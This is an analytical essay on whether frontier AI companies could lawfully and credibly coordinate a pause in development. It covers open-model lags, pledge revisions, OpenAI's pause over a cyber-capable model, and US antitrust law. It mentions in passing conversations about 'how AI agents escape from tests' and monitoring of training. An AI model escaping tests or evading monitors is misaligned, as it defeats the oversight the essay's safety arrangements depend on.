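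The gap seems larger for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, matched the level closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a UK government institute's estimate of four to seven months.

Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, so private tests may give a fairer picture. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understated how far open models lag by almost a factor of two, so a measured gap of four months would really be nearly eight. According to the analysis, tests can also overstate the gap, because the outside services on which people often run open models can make them perform worse. All these estimates leave out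 models that leading companies have not released, so the full gap between the laboratories is probably larger.

Even so, a model several months behind can be very useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's products so profitable. Coding is a large part of AI research, so an outsider could use such models to speed up its own research.

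How much outsiders can undermine an agreement depends heavily on how much they rely on distillation. The essay *America First* suggests that if Chinese progress comes largely from copying American models, slowing American developers alone might slow everyone. The essay calls this speculation, and it also credits Chinese developers with several techniques that American developers have adopted.

Suppose the American developers stop improving their models for a year, and an outsider is four months behind. It can still learn from the models they have already released, so it might catch up in about four months. After that, it would have no stronger model to copy. It would end the year eight months ahead if it kept up its usual pace, or two months ahead if its own research could sustain only a quarter of that pace. If it started eight months behind, those leads would be four months and one month.

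These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that American companies could pause for a few months without Chinese participation. Gaining the extra year or two for safety research that Amodei hopes for would be much harder without it. For a pause that long, members would need Chinese developers to join, or some way to restrict those developers' access to chips and American models. Members could also reserve the right to resume when an outsider came within, say, two months of them. This would let them use part of their lead for safety work without risking all of it, though with a four-month lead they might have to resume after only two months.

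Meta and SpaceX are closer to the lead than the Chinese developers, and an American pause of any length would need both to take part. If SAFA tried to set the pace of development with only its three founders, Meta and SpaceX would start gaining on them immediately.

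## Whether companies can hold a common position and keep their word

Even if Meta and SpaceX joined SAFA's founders, the five companies would still have to agree on how far to slow down. Each would then have to persuade its own board, investors and researchers to accept the agreement, and keep to it when it became expensive.

### What the companies asked for in 2026

| Company | On the pace of development | On common rules |
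|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Slow down, with speed limits on recursive self-improvement | Helps plan SAFA; wants a law with compulsory testing |
| OpenAI | Pace the frontier, by means still to be worked out | Helps plan SAFA; wants compulsory audits and a federal framework |
| Google DeepMind | A coordinated slowdown if matters become serious enough | Proposed a body like FINRA; Google helps plan SAFA |
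| Meta | Each company chooses its own pace | Rejects industry-wide coordination |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Hold back new capabilities from the public, since research is unlikely to slow | Favourable in July, reportedly opposed in August |

Anthropic and OpenAI have fairly close positions. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI later asked California to make developers monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training. It also argued that the law should require every developer, itself included, to publish its progress towards recursive self-improvement. But Anthropic wants a limit on that progress, which would burden developers much more than disclosure. A negotiator for both companies could safely offer a government the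 disclosure rule but not the limit.

SpaceX would be harder to represent. Musk praised Hassabis's plan in July, but by Sinha's account, the head of SpaceX's AI business helped stop a federally backed version in August. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reported that Musk responded to Amodei's essay in September with "Dario is right".

The companies also disagree about open-weight models. Meta signed the July letter defending these models. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic instead published its own position three days later, denying that it had ever wanted a ban but calling for a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

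House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September, in an interview that Scripps News carried, that "there's no consensus among" AI companies on the standards and guardrails they should adopt. Six rival companies signed the White House Accord later that month, but they seem to have agreed on roughly what the least demanding of them would accept. The newsletter AI Central complains that the accord requires less than any of the six had publicly demanded, and mostly controls they already had. The complaint is fair for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had called for federal rules days before, but wrong for Meta, whose chief executive had rejected a common approach and reportedly drafted the text.

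### How a decision rule changes the result

That is to be expected when everybody has to agree. Suppose five companies must choose how long to delay their next large training runs, and they prefer delays of 0, 1, 3, 6 and 9 months. They lengthen the delay one month at a time as long as enough of them vote to continue.

If the decision must be unanimous, the company that wants no delay blocks any delay. If four votes are enough, the companies agree to one month. Under majority rule they agree to three months, because three companies want at least that much and only two want more.

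Majority rule also gives companies little reason to exaggerate. If the company that wants a 9-month delay demanded 24 months, the vote would still result in a 3-month delay. If the five companies averaged their preferences instead, the same exaggeration would lengthen the delay from 3.8 months to 6.8.

But the companies that lost the vote may leave. If the two that wanted 0 and 1 months both go, the other three prefer 3, 6 and 9 months, and a majority of them would vote for 6. The company that wanted 3 months has then lost a vote and may leave too. The body becomes stricter as it shrinks, until its only members are companies that would have been careful anyway.

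A penalty for leaving can stop this. Suppose a company loses 1 unit for each month of delay beyond what it prefers, and 2 units if it leaves. The company that prefers no delay will put up with two months but not three. To keep all five members at three months, the body would have to raise the penalty to at least 3 units. The voting rule determines what the body decides, but the penalty limits what its least willing member will accept. An independent board like the one Hassabis described would face the same limit, even though the companies would no longer have most of the votes.

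### Satisfying members and a government

A developers' body would also have to deal with governments, which want different things than its members do. In *The Organization of Business Interests* (1981), the social scientists Philippe Schmitter and Wolfgang Streeck argued that every business association has to follow two logics. Under the logic of membership, it must give companies enough of what they want to make them join, pay dues and stay. Under the logic of influence, it must give officials a reason to bargain with it, such as reliable information, moderate demands and some assurance that its members will do as it promises.

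The two logics often conflict. Suppose officials want SAFA to report every serious incident within three days and name the company, while members want to send anonymous quarterly summaries. If SAFA's negotiator accepts the officials' terms, some members may resign. If she insists on the members' terms, the officials learn little from her reports and may write a law without her.

Schmitter and Streeck also saw that a government can strengthen an association against its members by giving it powers or privileges that companies can't get elsewhere. FINRA has such powers, but the planned SAFA would not, so it would probably have to give more weight to what its members want.

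It also isn't obvious which part of the government SAFA should try to satisfy, since a position that pleased the White House would probably alarm Senator Bernie Sanders, and vice versa. According to ABC News, the White House does not want the United States to lose its edge over China. In August Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg demanding that they pause AI development, and threatened that the Senate would act if they did not.

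### Disagreement inside the companies

On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published their request for pacing tools in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They called for an international effort with US support, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among those who signed. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies.

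In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quotes an early signature count that used LinkedIn to estimate each company's headcount.

| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These shares are small, although the organisers seem to have focused on senior people. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed despite Zuckerberg's views. SpaceX was conspicuously missing.

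The people who signed the statement did not all want the same thing. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than the present one, according to a comment that thezvi quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. His colleague Micah Carroll wanted to be ready for a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the statement is far too mild, complained that "emerging risks" could mean either more break-ins or the replacement of humanity. thezvi agrees that the wording is ambiguous but thinks this was deliberate and sensible, because it let more people sign. Anyone turning the statement into a rule would have to choose one of these meanings and would lose some of the support.

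Six weeks later Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He had moved to Anthropic because he considered it the more cautious of the two. Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* reports that he thinks preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed but publicly agreed with him about the danger. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade.

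Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's resignation and planned to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition makes all the companies spend too little on safety, and he does not single out any one of them for blame. He says many of his former colleagues feel trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. He thinks merely holding progress at its present pace could count as success.

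Employees can punish a company for breaking its word by exposing the breach or resigning. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises to show complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, to accept anonymous reports of breaches, and not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Somebody inside would therefore have a fair chance of noticing a breach and could make it public. But the employees most likely to resign over a broken promise are those who care most about safety, so each resignation may leave fewer people to object to the next breach. A researcher who dislikes a pause can also resign and take what she knows to a rival that isn't pausing.

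### Who can commit a company

In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had full legal authority over the company, dismissed Altman for not being candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Many of them stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. A representative with a mandate from a company's directors should therefore also ask whether the company's staff and investors will let the directors honour it.

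Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a legal duty to act in the interests of the corporation and its shareholders. Courts there rarely overrule a board that has informed itself and acted in good faith. A board could probably defend a short pause on the ground that a catastrophe would ruin the company, but it would have more trouble explaining why it gave up the lead to a competitor for a year.

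Anthropic and OpenAI have more freedom because they are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This allows a board to be cautious but does not require it. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors for neglecting that balance, so a rival or a member of the public could not use this law to make Anthropic keep its word.

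A board may also have difficulty binding its successors. In *Quickturn Design Systems v. Shapiro* (1998), Delaware's supreme court struck down a takeover defence that would have kept a newly elected board from using one of its powers for six months. Ordinary contracts do survive a change of directors, however, so developers would probably be safer with a contract that made a company pay for ending a pause early than with one in which its board gave up the right to end it.

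Zuckerberg can commit his company more easily than most chief executives because he controls a majority of the votes at Meta, but he is also the least willing. Amodei has no such control over Anthropic's board.

Selling shares to the public would bring in shareholders who expect growth. ABC News reported in September that OpenAI was putting off its listing for the year while it continued its safety work, which suggests that managers see some conflict between listing and safety. But a listing can make a promise more expensive to break. If a company told investors that it would pause in certain circumstances but never meant to, those who lost money could sue.

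### Pledges that developers rewrote

Several developers had already promised to stop under certain conditions, without waiting for a common body. Anthropic did so in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds, such as substantial help with making biological weapons, and required stricter safeguards at each one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

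Anthropic withdrew that commitment on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures the company will take regardless of what others do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Of the industry-wide measures, Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It reasoned that if one careful developer paused while the rest went on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the pledge before having to act on it.

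Anthropic (2026) also gave more practical reasons. Tests were too imprecise to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for instance, but this was not enough to show that they were dangerous, and slower laboratory trials finished only after stronger models had appeared. US policy had shifted towards competitiveness, and no company could achieve the highest levels of security without government help. Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

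According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outside observers thought that Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Firstpost reported that the company cited "heightened competition". Admitting the change was better than quietly lowering the standard. But the result is the same for a rival deciding whether to rely on Anthropic, because the pledge lasted 29 months and ended when Anthropic decided to end it.

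In its place, Anthropic made two promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly capable model can make such a case, it will delay until it can too. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless rival, which is when a pause would be hardest to keep. If every developer adopted the second promise, they could all end up waiting for the others to act first, and a body that could vouch for each of them might get them to act.

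Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each revised their frameworks in 2025 and 2026. The table gives the main changes.

| Date | Framework | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to adjust requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Looser |
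| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard must cover | Looser |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Covered more kinds of risk | Stricter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Withdrew the pledge to pause; added regular risk reports | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Began assessing some risks earlier and raised a security standard | Stricter |
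| April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | Let its Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of risk reports | Stricter |
| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Narrowed its threshold for automated research | Looser |

Revisions do not always weaken a framework. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented Google DeepMind's September version as its most comprehensive yet, and Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the next version as adding protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. A year earlier, Anthropic had dropped sophisticated insiders from the threats its own standard covered, because it thought few employees could steal a model and the misuse it feared did not depend on theft.

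A small change in a definition can matter as much as the loss of a pledge. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If AI tools doubled the speed of research while other obstacles halved it, leaving progress at its old pace, this would not cross the threshold under the July revision. Anthropic argues that such a balance could well continue. A rival could reply that AI already accounts for half of the current pace, and that progress would speed up sharply if the obstacles eased.

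OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set conditions on the clause that lets the company relax its requirements in response to rivals. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Critics quoted by Fortune (2025) still objected that one careless competitor could give OpenAI a reason to lower its requirements, and that OpenAI's own leaders would make the final decision.

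Yet OpenAI also provides the best example of a developer keeping a pledge. Its framework called for a halt in development if a model reached the "Critical" level of danger before safeguards were ready. On 7 August 2026 the company determined that its then-unreleased model Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the paper was published on 18 August. New monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety.

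OpenAI did this without waiting for its rivals, which counts against the idea that no company can stop alone. But two weeks is far less than the year or two Amodei hoped for, and OpenAI itself decided what the pledge required. Sanders quoted the same promise to "halt further development" and thought it called for a much broader pause. By 1 September OpenAI had judged its safeguards good enough to release Astra, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI's Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold*. It had already announced that it would revise the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for applying the framework in July, which the company denies.

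At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in the company. Nobody outside Anthropic has to consent. The company promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so rivals might not learn that a pledge has been withdrawn until it no longer applies.

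A developers' body could ask each company's board to authorise its representative to accept delays up to a stated length, and to promise 90 days' notice before withdrawing. The other members could then prepare to resume on the same day as the company that withdrew, which would gain little from withdrawing first unless it had already resumed in secret.

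## Whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow down

A written promise to give 90 days' notice before ending a pause would also be evidence that competitors had agreed to hold back their products, which American antitrust law often forbids. The companies' lawyers might therefore block an agreement that all the chief executives wanted.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would ban ordinary business deals, since a baker who sells all of today's bread to one hotel can't sell it to anyone else. The Supreme Court therefore reads it as banning only unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also covers only agreements, so customers can't use it to sue a company that decides independently to slow down.

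A few kinds of agreement between competitors are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without asking what effect they had or why the companies made them. They include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which the Supreme Court set out in three steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition in some market. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

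If Google and OpenAI built a test for hacking ability together and each decided for itself what to do about the results, a court would probably use the rule of reason, and the companies would have a good chance of winning. An agreement that neither will train a larger model until next June looks much more like oil producers agreeing to leave their wells shut. Holland & Knight also distinguishes companies that agree to slow down together from companies that pay for joint safety research while each sets its own timetable.

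Pausing training differs from limiting oil production, because AI companies could still serve more customers with the models they have. But antitrust law protects competition in developing products as well as in selling them. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled.

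A court would not necessarily treat a pause as illegal per se. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on the number of televised college football games, because sports teams have to agree on some rules to offer any games at all. It still struck the limit down. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, adds that courts sometimes avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), he nevertheless sees a considerable risk that a court would apply the per se rule to a formal pausing agreement. AI companies, unlike football teams, don't need their rivals' cooperation to make their product.

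### Why safety is a weak defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's code of ethics barred members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would tempt engineers to do cheap work that could get people killed. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, judges can consider how an agreement affects competition, but not whether competition is good. Congress had already decided that it was, and only Congress could make an exception.

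This is a serious problem for AI developers, because their main reason for a pacing agreement is that racing is dangerous. The ruling may also limit what officials can do. An unnamed expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought it arguably prevented the antitrust agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that judges might be more lenient with AI companies because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from them. However, the Court was not persuaded by the similar risk that a collapsing bridge poses to people who never hired the engineer.

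Developers would do better to argue that their agreement helps competition. If hospitals can't tell safe models from unsafe ones, companies have little reason to compete on safety, and a common test would give them a reason. The Court left room for this argument in the engineers' case when it said that some professional rules might promote competition. The argument works well for shared tests and incident reports, but it is much harder to make for a limit on training, which keeps some models from reaching customers.

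Good intentions aren't much of a defense either. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., refused new cases until the city paid them more. They argued that higher pay would improve their clients' representation. The Supreme Court still held that the boycott was illegal per se.

### Coordinated pausing

The most detailed plan for a pause comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023). It has five steps.

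1. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume work only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

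Suppose company A discovers that its new model can break into hospital computers without help. If only A stops, company B may finish a similar model a month later, and A will have given up its lead with little benefit. The third step prevents this by making B stop too, but it also creates most of the legal risk, because a test of A's model keeps B's product off the market.

Even the warning to B could reveal how capable A's unreleased model is and when A had planned to sell it. Felstead notes that exchanging such information can make collusion easier. An outside tester could reduce this risk by telling B which capability to look for without disclosing A's scores or release date.

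Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their plan, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each.

| Version | What developers promise | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though the public may press them to pause | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | Each signs its own contract with the same auditor, and pauses when the auditor reports a failure by any developer | Significant, but easier to defend than a direct agreement |
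| Pausing agreement | Each promises the others that it will pause | Considerable, because a court could treat it as a limit on output |
| Pausing requirement | Nothing to one another, since the law makes them pause | None |

A court can find an agreement among companies that never dealt with one another directly, so the mutual auditor may not protect developers even though none of them signs anything with a competitor. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors letters that named all eight as addressees and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on rival cinemas. The distributors accepted the main demands, and the Supreme Court held that they had conspired, because each knew that the plan depended on the others. Similarly, an AI developer would probably sign with the auditor only if it expected its rivals to sign too.

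Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would still improve the companies' chances of having their agreement judged under the rule of reason. The tests would need to leave the auditor little discretion, so that nobody could use a failed test as an excuse to slow the market.

A promise that one company makes alone can also lead to an agreement between competitors. In its charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to consent to its help. The two would then have an agreement not to compete.

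### Why an effective pause is easier to attack

A pause needs commitments, notice, verification and consequences for cheating. Felstead observes that a plaintiff would use the same things to prove that competitors had made an agreement and what its terms were. The signed promise establishes the agreement, the notices show competitors reacting to one another's tests, and the inspectors' records show that everyone complied. A fine imposed on a member for training too early would be evidence that the limit was real.

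Companies could try to protect themselves by keeping the arrangement vague, with no written limits and no inspectors. Such an agreement would be harder for a plaintiff to prove, but much easier for members to cheat on. In the two-company example, raising the chance of catching a cheat or the size of the fine makes restraint more attractive but also adds to the evidence against the companies.

In 1941 the Supreme Court condemned a private enforcement scheme run by the Fashion Originators' Guild, a group of dress designers that had tried in the 1930s to stop shops from selling copies of its members' designs. The guild sent inspectors into shops, held hearings, fined members who broke its rules, and cut off shops that kept selling copies. The Court described the guild as "an extra-governmental agency" with its own tribunals, and held that it could not excuse the boycott by showing that it protected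 designers from copying.

If a developers' body persuaded chip makers to stop supplying a company that refused to join, the company could sue over the boycott. Its case would be weaker if the body denied it a safety certificate after a fair test that any developer could take.

A company's lawyers may advise against signing even if they think it could win in court. Felstead expects them to worry about years of litigation, class actions and suits by state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials choose not to. The Justice Department can also prosecute violations of section 1 as crimes, with prison sentences of up to ten years, although it usually reserves criminal charges for price-fixing and similar schemes.

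### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the first lawsuit. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California, and they want to represent all paying US subscribers to those services. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

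The plaintiffs have no evidence of secret meetings and no incriminating emails, which antitrust plaintiffs usually look for, and say they don't need any. As Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they allege that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other chief executives' replies as the acceptance. They also cite Amodei's remark that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, which is government permission for competitors to make an agreement that the law might otherwise forbid. They say the remark shows that the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without a waiver shows intent.

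Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs accept the need to slow AI development for safety. They object to the companies deciding on it together instead of each taking responsibility for its own products. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The plaintiffs give up little by conceding this, because the Supreme Court has long protected companies that jointly lobby for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors.

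*Interstate Circuit* gives the plaintiffs some support, because the film distributors also accepted a plan that depended on everyone taking part. But those distributors changed their contracts, and it is unclear what the AI companies agreed to do. Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but he also thought research was unlikely to slow. None of the replies set a date or a limit on training. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and companies that merely behave alike do not violate section 1. The subscribers would also have to show that the services improved more slowly than they would have otherwise, and that this harmed them.

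The plaintiffs are asking for a jury trial, an injunction and treble damages, which are three times their proven losses. Suppose 50 million subscribers paid $20 a month, and a six-month slowdown made the service worth 10% less. Each subscriber would have lost $12, for a total of $600 million, and the companies would owe $1.8 billion. The plaintiffs could collect the whole amount from any one company. But the injunction might matter more to a developers' body, because it could stop the companies from coordinating on pace even if they were willing to pay damages.

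A public offer can lead to an enforcement action even if nobody accepts it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair methods of competition without proving an agreement. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had told investors on a public call that the company would end a price war if its only rival did the same. Anthropic's June offer to slow down if others verifiably did so has a similar form, although it concerned safety and left the terms open.

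SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and move the claims against it from court to private arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let the company separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). By early December, no ruling had been reported on whether the companies had made an unlawful agreement.

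### The dispute over a waiver

In his essay, Amodei wrote that the US government should mediate safety discussions between the companies "or at least enable" them. He thought the government would not have to take part but would have to issue a narrow waiver. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disagreed, saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could discuss safety without a waiver, as The Indian Express reported in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He pointed to airlines and other industries whose members help one another with safety.

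Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because they seem to have meant different kinds of cooperation. Lehane was talking about conversations, which companies can usually hold if they avoid prices and product plans. Amodei also wanted limits on development, and an agreement to stop training carries far more legal risk than a meeting about how AI agents escape from tests.

Officials of both parties have been sceptical. Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. His predecessor, Lina Khan, said AI companies have no exemption from existing law. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that the companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that antitrust law already permits legitimate work on safety. Mondaq's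 *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects these responses and notes that a joint slowdown raises harder questions than sharing information about threats does.

The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said on 17 September that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting, but that none had asked for one. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* adds that the administration was considering updating its guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks to cover AI.

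*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. This went well beyond the narrow waiver for conversations that Amodei had described. The administration called the bid "moat-digging", a phrase Ferguson had used in September. President Trump had also called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, so he seems unlikely to sponsor an exemption based on that danger.

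The word "waiver" can also be misleading, because the agencies can't waive other people's right to sue. Even if the FTC and the Justice Department had both approved the companies' plans in writing, the subscribers could still have filed their case. Protection from private plaintiffs would have to come from a statute.

### Lawful ways to cooperate

Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than people assume. Miller thinks the argument over a waiver has made the companies' position look worse than it is. It is less clear how much room the law leaves for a joint pause.

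| Route | Could it cover a joint pause? | Would it protect against private lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | In part, if the agencies promised to use the rule of reason | No, though a judge might find it persuasive |
| Business review letter | Only the particular plan that officials had reviewed | No |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Probably not | It limits damages for the research it covers |
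| Defense Production Act | Perhaps, with the president's approval | Yes, for conduct within the approved plan |
| New exemption from Congress | Yes, if Congress included pauses | Yes, within its terms |
| Law or order requiring a pause | Yes | Yes, for doing what it requires |

Guidance is probably the easiest to obtain. In 2000 the FTC and the Justice Department published guidelines on cooperation between competitors, but they withdrew them in December 2024. They were writing new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The old guidelines would not have helped frontier developers much. In them, the agencies promised not to challenge most research partnerships if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with them. If SAFA's three founders did their research together, only two other American developers, Meta and SpaceX, would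 be near the frontier.

The agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity is a more promising model. It reassured companies that they could exchange technical details of attacks and defences, and similar guidance could cover AI developers' incident reports. But the statement covered only information sharing, not agreements to delay a product. Guidance on pauses would have to specify when the rule of reason applies to a safety pause, what evidence must support the pause, and how long it may last.

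The Justice Department issues business review letters to companies that describe a specific plan in advance. It can reply that it does not currently intend to sue, that it would sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. SAFA's founders could submit their rules and get an answer before they had much to lose. Several of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts favoured such letters over an exemption, though one stressed that the replies would have to be prompt. A reply that took six months would be of little use to a company that had to act soon after its model failed a test.

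Congress passed the original version of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in 1984 to encourage competitors to do research together. The act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research, testing and related exchanges of information. Companies that notify the government of their venture owe only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit, so the $1.8 billion in the example above would fall to $600 million. Joint tests of dangerous capabilities would probably qualify.

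The Act probably would not cover a pause. It excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products, and Felstead reads this as excluding a developmental pause. It also generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, and a limit on training fits that description well. Felstead proposes an amendment to cover pauses that have narrow safety triggers, a time limit and a transparent process that outsiders can review. The Act also protects standards organisations that follow open and balanced procedures, but not the companies taking part. SAFA might therefore be safer from a lawsuit than Google, OpenAI or Anthropic.

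The closest thing to the waiver Amodei wants may already exist in Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies when there may be a direct threat to national defence, which the act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general has to find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow an approved agreement then have a defence against federal and state antitrust suits. The government used Section 708 to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. A pause to protect the internet from AI agents might fit, but a pause to study alignment would be harder to justify, and the president would have to believe in the threat.

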